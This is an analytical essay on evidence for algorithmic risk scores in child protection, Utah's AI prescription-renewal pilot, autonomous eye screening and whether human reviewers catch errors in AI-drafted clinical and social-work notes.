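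*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, is the strongest evidence in favour of risk scores. The trial covered 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They could look up a score from 1 to 20 for some households, chosen at random, but saw no score for the rest. A household kept its assignment if it was reported again.

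The tool resembled Allegheny's, and some of the same people built it. It based its predictions mostly on the household's past contact with child protection and used nothing from the new allegation. Its developers excluded race, ethnicity and disability. About 48% of children with the highest score, 20, would enter foster care within two years, so even that score was wrong about half the time.

Grimon and Mills judged the results mainly by hospital records, which answers one of the critics' complaints, because a hospital's record of a broken arm doesn't depend on what a caseworker thinks of the family. In the February 2026 version of the paper, children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 132 per 1,000 children instead of 166.

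That result falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also improved, and that change was statistically significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. When they counted visits in any of the six categories, the drop was 13% and the evidence was weaker (p = 0.100). But all six measures improved, which would be a little surprising if the tool had no effect.

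The teams seem to have got these results by choosing better among families with similar scores. They did not do it by following the score, since they investigated no more families overall, and no more of the high-scoring children, than teams without it. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with the score talked more about who had custody, about siblings, and about what had changed since earlier reports.

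The score may have helped mainly by summarising a long file, which left the team more time to think about the new allegation. That possibility complicates the case for prediction. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that seeing any score might have drawn attention to the family's history. The trial had no third group of teams that received a short written history without a score. If a written history worked as well, an agency could get the benefit without ranking families, though it would still rely on the same lopsided records.

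The findings on race are encouraging but tentative. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, but with it they investigated the two groups at similar rates. A low score may have reassured staff who would otherwise have been suspicious, which is the opposite of what critics fear. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Earlier drafts also reported a highly significant reduction in the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others. Grimon and Mills traced that result to a problem with a statistical command, and after they corrected the problem, the reduction was no longer distinguishable from chance.

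The study also simulated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children. The county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did, with no sign that this would have reduced harm to them more. Both this study and the Allegheny analysis are evidence against letting a score decide by itself.

The tool's developers had close ties to the trial. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the tool, supplied the scores and the random assignments, and the study belongs to a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. The hospital data came from elsewhere, so there is less reason to suspect the main result. The county is also richer than the national average and 92% white, and its workers made decisions in teams, so a screener working alone in a poorer, more diverse city might use the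 same score very differently.

The evidence doesn't support the claim that a score must make things worse when staff are free to ignore it, but it doesn't justify a national rollout either. One trial with a borderline result on injuries is a good reason to run a second, preferably in a place like Pittsburgh and with a group that receives the history but no score.

### Tools that governments dropped

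Oregon withdrew its screening tool in 2022. Wang and colleagues link the decision to published criticism of racial bias in Allegheny's similar tool. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence about public trust than about how Oregon's tool performed. Grimon and Mills note that worries about bias have held back adoption in other states too, which they see as a reason for more evaluations.

Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, planned to look for vulnerable children before anyone had reported a concern. Its system would have given families points for things such as a parent's mental illness, unemployment or missed medical appointments. The plan stalled in 2018 after critics objected to the surveillance of ordinary families. A more accurate system wouldn't have met their objection, because they didn't want the municipality to combine those records at all. A parent who knows that a missed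 appointment adds points may become more careful about what she tells a doctor, which would make it harder to find the families who need help.

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which affected families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of these tools. Allegheny commissioned an ethical analysis before it launched its tool.

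### Singapore's alerts

On 22 September 2026, after the death of four-year-old Megan Khung, Singapore's Ministry of Social and Family Development officially launched SAFER, a unit that brings together information held by different agencies. Megan's mother and her mother's former boyfriend had abused her for more than a year, and several agencies had each known only part of what was happening.

SAFER covers children under seven in families with child protection concerns. Its algorithm combines information from the police, the Central Narcotics Bureau, an abuse helpline and preschools, according to The Straits Times' *New MSF unit analyses data from police, CNB and other agencies*. It looks for events such as a parent's arrest for drug offences or a child's withdrawal from preschool. Trained staff check each possible concern against the facts of the case and consult the existing case managers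 before passing the concern on.

In its first two months, the unit identified about 600 cases for review and passed 70 of them on. Only one of the 70 was previously unknown to the authorities. In one of the others, both parents had been arrested for drug offences but hadn't told the family service centre, whose worker visited the home and noticed nothing wrong. The alert led officials to reassess the children's safety, and the children stayed with relatives.

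This example shows why social workers welcome the alerts. In The Straits Times' *MSF's new SAFER unit alerted social workers to protect young child*, several said families hide important facts out of shame or fear. A parent can also challenge an alert about an arrest more easily than a score of 17, because she can say the police released her without charge.

The counts are weak evidence of whether SAFER protects children. Staff used their own judgement to pass on about 12% of the cases they reviewed, and some of those 70 children may have been safe. Nobody has published what happened to the other 530, so the figures would not show whether staff wrongly set any aside. They also leave out children whom the algorithm never identified. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to know how many of the 70 cases would have come to light anyway.

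The ministry says SAFER would have identified Megan's case for review when she left her preschool, about five months before she died. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence because designers who know how a case ended can easily choose a warning sign that fits it. A fairer test would count how many other young children in families with concerns left preschool that month, and how many of them were in danger.

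The Straits Times' *Can big data save the next Megan Khung?* suggests that SAFER could also monitor tens of thousands of closed cases. This could identify families who are sliding back into crisis. But it would also keep families under observation after they had resolved the original problem, and their past contact with the state would lead to more contact, which is the cycle critics describe.

### Language models that read case notes

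Most risk scores count events, such as earlier referrals, and ignore what caseworkers wrote about them. Language models can read the notes, so in principle they could pick up both that a father was reported twice and that he has since finished his anger management course. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested something like this with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The aim was to track families' progress towards the goals in their service plans rather than to predict harm, because the agency worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long.

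The researchers used Llama 3.1, a model small enough to run on local computers, so the notes never had to leave those machines. They gave it 6,031 notes from 100 cases and asked whether each one showed work or progress on an activity in the family's plan. Moon also read every note and consulted colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

The model and the human agreed on 80% of notes in cases that lasted less than about five months, and on 73% in cases that lasted roughly eight to thirteen months. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), fell from 0.60 in the short cases to 0.40 in the eight-to-thirteen-month cases, and was 0.47 in the longest. Most of the model's errors were labeling notes as progress when there was none. In the eight-to-thirteen-month cases, it did this for 47% of the notes that the human had marked as irrelevant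 to the plan.

If an agency used such a tool to decide when to close cases, this kind of error could lead it to end a child's support too early. The longest cases were also the ones where the plan went out of date. For instance, a plan might ask a father to communicate better with his child, and then a court might put him under house arrest somewhere else. Staff would turn to the new problem, and their notes would have less and less to do with the old goal.

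Some of the errors look fixable. The model didn't recognise a hospital's acronym or a legal form used in mental health care, and the researchers had removed names, which made it harder to tell which parent had done what. A newer model with access to the agency's vocabulary would probably do better. Other cases were hard for everyone. One plan called for the parents to work with a family mediator, but they argued so much that the caseworker reluctantly mediated herself. A manager might not count this as progress on the plan, but agency staff could also see a case for counting it. A better model can't resolve that disagreement, and the agency would have to settle it before judging whether the software was right.

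## The case for letting some tools act alone

Specialists can usually agree on whether an eye is diseased, whereas agency staff may disagree about whether a family is making progress. When a task has a right answer and software finds it more often than the available professional, requiring the professional's approval can make the results worse. The professional will overrule some correct outputs as well as some wrong ones, and the patient has to wait for the review. Supporters of autonomous tools would drop the approval requirement for a few such tasks.

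*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity* (Abràmoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial at an eye hospital in Bangladesh. The researchers randomly chose the days on which patients cleared by the software could leave without waiting to see a specialist. On those days the clinic completed care for about 1.6 patients per specialist hour, compared with 1.1 on other days.

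The other argument is that some places have no professional to ask. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to a company proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). If a patient there runs out of blood pressure pills and can't use software to get more, they may go several weeks without them.

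### People, software and the two together

In experiments, a person and an AI working together often do worse than one of them alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with AI did better than people without it, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone.

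In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, software alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, software alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Apparently, people who were good at the task could tell when to trust the software, while people who were bad at it overruled good advice. Across the pooled experiments, adding a person also tended to improve results when the person was better than the software, and to worsen them when the software was better.

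Those experiments used older software, and many of the tasks had little to do with medicine. Later studies with doctors had mixed results. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, asked 20 clinicians to list possible diagnoses for difficult cases from a medical journal. The correct diagnosis was in the top ten 34% of the time when clinicians worked unaided, 52% when they used a language model, and 59% when the model worked alone. But Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, found that on questions about what to do next, the model alone and doctors using it did not differ significantly. Doctors with the model scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it.

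All of these tests used written cases in which somebody had already picked out the relevant facts. A tool that acts alone has to get the facts from the patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) showed how much this matters in a randomised study of 1,298 members of the British public. Language models given the full text of a medical scenario named a relevant condition 95% of the time. When people played the patient and consulted the same models, the people named one less than 35% of the time, which was no better than people without a model. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't follow good advice.

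Evidence from real patients is much thinner. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) looked at 461 online urgent-care visits in Los Angeles, in which software questioned the patient and made recommendations before a doctor took over. Expert reviewers rated 77% of the software's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the doctors' final decisions. They considered 2.8% of the software's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful. These results favour the software, but the company that made it was involved in the study, and the reviewers had only the record of each visit. No patient received treatment based on the software's recommendations alone. The 2025 study at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya involved far more patients, but it compared clinicians with and without AI, so it can't show how the AI would have performed without clinicians.

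Developers have since replaced the language models tested in the written-case studies, and newer ones would probably score higher. Higher scores would strengthen the argument against compulsory approval only if doctors did not also get better at recognising the model's remaining mistakes.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

IDx-DR, the eye-screening tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018, has some of the best evidence of any autonomous tool in medicine. It detects diabetic retinopathy, which often causes no symptoms until it has damaged sight. People with diabetes therefore need regular checks, but many don't get them.

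*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs for the software after four hours of training. Professional photographers also took more detailed images, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded without seeing the software's results. The researchers had set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in advance.

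Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software flagged 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 90%. About one in 23 of the people it cleared had more than mild retinopathy. The tool's maker, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial, but the outside reading centre and the targets set in advance limited the company's ability to skew the results in the product's favour. Eye doctors did not do the same task in the trial, so it doesn't prove that the software is more accurate than they are.

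The tool refers a patient only if it finds more than mild retinopathy, and it gives no result if the photographs are not good enough. It can't diagnose glaucoma or any other condition, and it doesn't choose a treatment. The FDA also excluded patients who were pregnant, had already had certain eye treatments, or had symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, which need a doctor's attention even if the software would have cleared the photographs.

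The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the tool's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that makers of autonomous tools should do this. A clinic that uses the tool on a patient whom the FDA excluded would still be responsible for that choice.

The strongest later evidence is about access. In the ACCESS trial (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), researchers randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an immediate test with the software or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed the test, but only 22% of the second group had an eye examination within six months. So even a perfect specialist would have found at most about 22 of every 100 cases in the second group, while software with 87% sensitivity would flag 87 in the first. Only 64%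 of those with an abnormal result then saw a specialist, which cuts the 87 to about 56. (The 87% comes from adults, so this is a rough comparison.)

One tool's success doesn't show that competing tools work as well. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven retinopathy algorithms from five companies on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The least sensitive algorithm would have missed about half the cases, and a clinic could not have learned this from the FDA's approval of a similar product.

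### How Utah's renewal pilot works

Utah began using AI to renew prescriptions with much less evidence. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules so that a company can test a product. In October 2025 the office signed a one-year agreement with Doctronic, a New York health technology company, and the service launched publicly in January 2026. State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

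A patient creates an account, proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks her name and the dose, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an American network of pharmacy dispensing records. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or the usual blood tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. The company charges $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

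The software must pass the case to a Utah-licensed doctor if the records conflict, the case is complex or the patient's condition suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. The agreement covers 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and treatments for diabetes and high blood pressure. The software can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid.

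Supervision loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The figures for the first two phases come from the signed agreement, but some news reports give different ones. Becker's gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

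The agreement lists the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no passing scores. The Utah Department of Commerce was stricter with a second renewal pilot, run by a company called Legion. The software must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

### Results and criticism in Utah

In the first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. After a second doctor reviewed those, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases. Doctors thought 31% of the cases the software sent to them had not needed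 their review.

At those rates, the software would recommend renewing 720 of every 1,000 requests. About 65 of these would worry the first doctor, and about 22 would satisfy neither doctor. If the tool acted alone, all 720 would go to the pharmacy. Neither the 91% nor the 97% would meet the standard Utah set for Legion, assuming the state counts agreement the same way.

When a doctor disagrees with the software, the software isn't always wrong. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, officials say that doctors agreed with it as often as they agreed with each other. But their agreement doesn't prove that it was right, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered. If it failed to ask about a recent fall, the doctor would not know that anything was missing. The American College of Physicians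 (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, therefore wants independent studies of whether the tool misses significant problems. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. None of this supports the claim by Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz, reported by Becker's, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company's other evidence is a study in which its software agreed with clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500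 urgent-care cases, but urgent care raises different problems from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. This was a good defence of the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about what would come after it.

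A more specific dispute was over whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it may not show that a hospital told the patient to stop taking one, or that her kidneys are getting worse. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) conceded that such information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. The office still decided against requiring access to the full record, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, Doctronic would have to recommend that patients share their record or have a free online appointment, and ask those who declined both why.

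The memo defends this choice by pointing out that busy clinics often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. Such light review lowers the standard the software has to beat. But the emergency refills also weaken the claim that patients would otherwise go without medication, at least for the first month.

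The same memo proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list and adding screening questions and regular doctor's visits for patients on blood thinners. It said the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it also proposed requiring blood tests for some drugs still on it. The list evidently needed more work when the pilot began.

By August 2026 Doctronic was still in the first phase, so nobody knew how the software performed without a doctor's approval. Utah nevertheless extended the idea to first prescriptions in October. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a pilot in which software from Nolla Health scans a patient's face and chooses among eight acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400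 in weekly batches, then checks at least 10% each month. Nolla met the medical board before the pilot started, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has also brought in outside evaluators for its new health pilots.

### Five tests for handing over a decision

Careful supporters of autonomous tools would let a tool make a decision alone only if someone can check the outcome, an error is reversible, the task is narrow, the person affected can refuse, and the decision involves no coercive power. The tool would also have to be accurate. The table applies the five conditions to six decisions.

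| Decision | Checkable outcome | Reversible error | Narrow task | Person can refuse | No coercive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening an eye image | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renewing a stable prescription | Partly | Usually | Yes, for most drugs | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting a care plan | Partly | Yes, while it is a draft | No | Yes, if staff offer a choice | Yes |
| Triaging a referral | Partly | Sometimes | No | Rarely | Depends on the agency |
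| Detaining a patient | Rarely | No | No | No | No |
| Removing a child | Rarely | No | No | No | No |

Eye screening is the strongest case for letting a tool act alone. A specialist can examine a sample of the people the software cleared, and the next annual test gives it another chance to find a slowly developing disease. Some patients will still lose sight permanently, so the clinic has to keep calling people in every year.

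Whether an AI tool should renew a prescription on its own depends on the drug. A patient given another month of antihistamines by mistake can stop taking them, but another month of a blood thinner could cause a serious bleed. Doctronic can only partly check the outcome, because the patient might go to a hospital that never reports the bleed to the company. Limiting renewals to 30 days helps because it restricts how long one mistake can last.

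A care plan covers too much of someone's life to count as a narrow task. Software can safely draft one if a member of staff then works through it with the person, but then staff haven't handed the decision to the software. If the council arranges care straight from the draft, omitting a bath visit has the same effect as deciding to leave someone unwashed.

A hospital might let software move urgent-looking referrals up the queue without staff approval, because a mistake usually just makes other patients wait a little longer. Wrongly closing a referral is riskier, since nobody may look at it again. In child protection, even moving a case up can lead to an investigation that the family can't opt out of. An agency could use software to put calls in order for its screeners, but it shouldn't let the software close them or open an investigation.

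Detaining a patient and removing a child from home fail nearly every test, and in England and Wales the law already reserves both decisions for people. The hardest problem is checking whether the decision was right. If a detained patient comes to no harm, the detention may have prevented it or may have been unnecessary. If a child is removed, nobody sees what would have happened at home. Without a way to tell right decisions from wrong ones, nobody could show that a machine was accurate enough to make them.

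### Liability, rare cases and the loss of contact

Critics ask who pays when no professional made the decision. One answer is for the manufacturer to carry the insurance, as in eye screening. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance, but its terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah's agreement preserved patients' legal remedies, and in May the state office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and exempting prescription renewals from the cap. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who wrote *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), considered the contract unclear about the company's accountability if an error injures someone. Insurance alone therefore doesn't answer the objection, and a state should settle the liability terms before the first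 patient signs up.

Rare cases are a harder problem. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient may mention a headache or rash at a renewal, and a clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. Supporters reply that the software asks about side effects every time, whereas a doctor approving refills from a queue may not ask at all. That is a fair point about common side effects, but even if all 1,250 patients in Utah's first two phases were unharmed, that would only rule out a rate of serious harm above about 1 in 400. Doctors miss rare reactions too, but they don't all miss the same ones, whereas a gap in the software's questions would affect every patient who uses it.

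Patients may also lose touch with their doctors. Doctronic does not alert the patient's own doctor to a renewal, although the renewal appears in the dispensing record, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says the company encourages patients to keep seeing their doctors and only fills gaps when the existing system is slow. The agreement also limits how many times a patient can renew before an appointment. How much contact a patient loses depends on what the software replaced. A patient with no doctor loses none, and one whose clinic used to approve refills without speaking to her loses very little. But a patient who used to phone a nurse who knew her may no longer have anyone to tell about symptoms such as dizziness.

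## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most plans for AI in social work and healthcare rely on a person to notice when the software is wrong. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people usually can't do this reliably, and that agencies use the promise of human review to justify tools they shouldn't be using.

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. He uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement when a tool produces an output, so his criticism doesn't cover audits or the power to switch a tool off. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by software, restrictions Green thinks agencies can get round with token reviewers. Fourteen stress that staff are free to disagree with the tool, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input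 without defining it precisely.

Green objects to relying on staff discretion because people often use it badly. American judges, for example, have frequently overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and several studies found that judges were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the software's reasoning doesn't reliably help, because an explanation can make people trust a wrong recommendation. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Green thinks the problem is partly the task itself. An agency adopts a tool because it predicts better than staff do, then asks the same staff to spot the tool's bad predictions, which can be harder than making a prediction themselves.

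He also thinks review requirements protect managers. An agency that would never let an inaccurate tool decide alone may feel safe using it if a social worker makes the final decision. The agency can then praise the software when things go well and blame the social worker when they don't. Austria's employment service advertised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

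Green would make agencies prove that human review works before they adopt a tool for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first have to justify in writing its use of the tool for that decision. If the decision needs a lot of individual judgement and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. If the decision needs little judgement and the tool has passed rigorous tests, the agency can mostly automate it. For cases between these two, the agency would have to show by experiment that people decide better with the tool than without it, ideally testing members of the public first and then the professionals who would use it. It would also need a plan for monitoring how staff respond to the tool after release. The agency couldn't use the tool until the public or an elected body had reviewed and approved its report.

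This process is demanding, but it doesn't require perfect reviewers. A tool could pass even if staff missed a third of its errors, as long as they did better with it than without it. Cost is a bigger problem, because a small council can't afford to run an experiment on every product it buys, although several councils could share one. Green's evidence also comes mostly from studies of predictions and risk scores, and he wrote before councils were using language models to draft case notes.

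### What social workers say about checking

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Scribe and prejudice?* (February 2026) looked at how British social workers check those notes. The researchers held 39 interviews with staff at 17 authorities from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. They then grouped the responses into themes, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026).

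The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote but disagreed about how accurate the tools were and what being the "human in the loop" involved. The time they spent checking a draft ranged from minutes to hours. Long assessments need more checking than phone calls, which could explain part of that range, but Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, also reports wide variation in views about who was responsible for oversight. If people in the same profession disagree about that, a manager's promise that "a social worker checks every note" is not very definite.

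In the institute's most worrying example, the software recorded suicidal thoughts that the person had never expressed. A social worker who caught the error could delete it in seconds, but if nobody noticed, the next worker might arrange an unnecessary crisis visit, or a court might treat the entry as evidence about a parent's mental health.

Councils had done little to find out how often this happens. The institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Eichler reports that councils' assessments focused more on efficiency than on effects on people.

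Interviews are good for discovering that a kind of error exists, or that two colleagues mean different things by "checking". They can't show how common the error is, because 39 people chosen for interview are not a random sample of social workers or of notes. More importantly, social workers can describe only the errors they noticed, so interviews can't measure how many errors get past reviewers. Someone who missed an invented sentence in March would honestly tell an interviewer in June that the notes had been fine.

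### How many errors there are to find

Audits can measure how many errors AI drafts contain, at least in medicine. Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors review 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) reports that the doctors found a 1.47% rate of hallucination (invented content) and a 3.45% rate of omission.

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but it is per sentence. If a note has 20 sentences, each with an independent 1.47% chance of containing an invention, the chance of at least one in the note is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. (Errors probably cluster in bad notes, which would make the true share lower.)

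Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some written for the study, through three commercial AI scribes and got 565 draft notes. AI models searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute each one that seemed important. The panel failed to refute at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Many of these errors concerned allergies or medication. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no examination could have happened.

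The researchers did not give the scribes any patient records, though a hospital often would. Excluding invented names and dates, which a record might have prevented, lowers the figure to 24.8%. Clinicians checked only a small sample of the results, and upheld 32 of the 33 errors they saw. Fox gives a contact address at Composo, a company that evaluates AI software and could benefit if buyers worried more about errors. The study's most useful finding is that its headline figure depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues changed only the AI reviewer's instructions, from a strict standard for what counted as an error to a lenient one, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A supplier's error rate is therefore of very little use unless the supplier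 also explains what it counted as an error.

Human-written notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's own comparison in which 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes for the same visits contained hallucinations. So a reviewer who misses errors in AI drafts would also have made some errors if she had written the notes herself.

Reviewers probably find omissions harder to catch than inventions. A doctor can see an invented medicine on the page and question it, but she will notice a missing remark about chest pain only if she remembers it. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* also points out that searching for omissions brings back some of the work the scribe was supposed to save. In four audits that Fox and colleagues compare with their own, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors where the audit counted errors, and appeared in 18% of notes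 where it counted notes. Home visits by social workers are often longer and have more people talking at once, so omissions may be at least as common there.

All these audits examined the notes the tools produced, so they don't measure what share of the errors a busy clinician would have corrected before signing. To measure that, researchers need to know where the errors are before the reviewer starts, and the easiest way is to plant them.

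### Doctors given faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and the others got recommendations without errors.

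Other doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with faulty advice scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That is an average over all six cases, but only three had faulty advice, so the loss in those three was about 28 points if the sound advice helped both groups equally. Around 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read a faulty recommendation may have been larger.

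The comparison group had perfect advice, which no real tool offers. The trial shows that training didn't protect doctors from bad advice, but not whether doctors with an imperfect tool do better or worse than doctors with no tool.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them change their minds. The researchers did not plant any of the AI's mistakes. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. Over 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

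In 48 of those decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48, or about 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Believable citations therefore seem to lead some physicians to give up correct answers, though the numbers are small and a physician who was already unsure may have been quicker to see support in a source.

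People can miss many of a tool's errors and still benefit from using it. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, found that participants became 13.4 points more accurate after correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after incorrect feedback. On those figures, the software would improve average accuracy if it were right more than about 26% of the time (4.8 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8)). For students, who gained 13.0 points and lost 9.6, the threshold would be about 42%. Most commercial tools would easily exceed both thresholds. But an improved average can hide serious harm to patients when the software leads someone to abandon a correct diagnosis, especially if it tends to fail on the same kinds of patient.

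Some results make reviewers look worse at catching errors than they are. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of the cases where the software's suggestion was correct and 40.0% of those where it was wrong. The cases the software got wrong may have been harder for clinicians too, so some of the gap would probably have appeared without the software.

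*Augmentation or erosion* reviews an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which produced the most dramatic figures. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment is better evidence that expertise gives only partial protection than of how often radiologists are misled in practice.

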